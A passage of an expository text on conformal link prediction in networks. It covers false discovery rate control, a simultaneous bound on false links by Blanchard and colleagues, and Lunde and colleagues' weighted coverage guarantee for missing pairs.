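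Controlling the FDR doesn't ensure that the method finds any links. In some of Marandon's simulated block models, the method found almost none at any α. If even the most promising unknown pairs are linked only half the time, no method can predict many links with an FDR of 10%.

The FDR is also an average over repeated draws, so a single list may contain a higher proportion of false links. Blanchard and colleagues bound the number of false links in a single draw, and their bound holds simultaneously for every p-value cut-off t. For m unknown pairs, their argument gives at most m(t + λ) false links. (The printed formula has 1 in place of t, which would make the bound vacuous.) With 10,000 unknown pairs, 10,000 calibration pairs and 95% confidence, their formula for λ gives 0.037. The bound is therefore at least 367 false links, so it is informative only for lists much longer than 367 pairs.

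Lunde and colleagues weaken the sampling assumption, requiring only that renumbering the nodes leaves the joint distribution of links, features and missing entries unchanged. Popular nodes may therefore have more complete records. The method's prediction sets have guaranteed coverage for observed pairs at any sample size. For missing pairs, the usual targets of link prediction, the method weights the calibration pairs by their estimated probability of being missing. The resulting coverage guarantee holds even if the user selects pairs for their high predicted values, but only in the limit of large networks and if not too many entries are missing.
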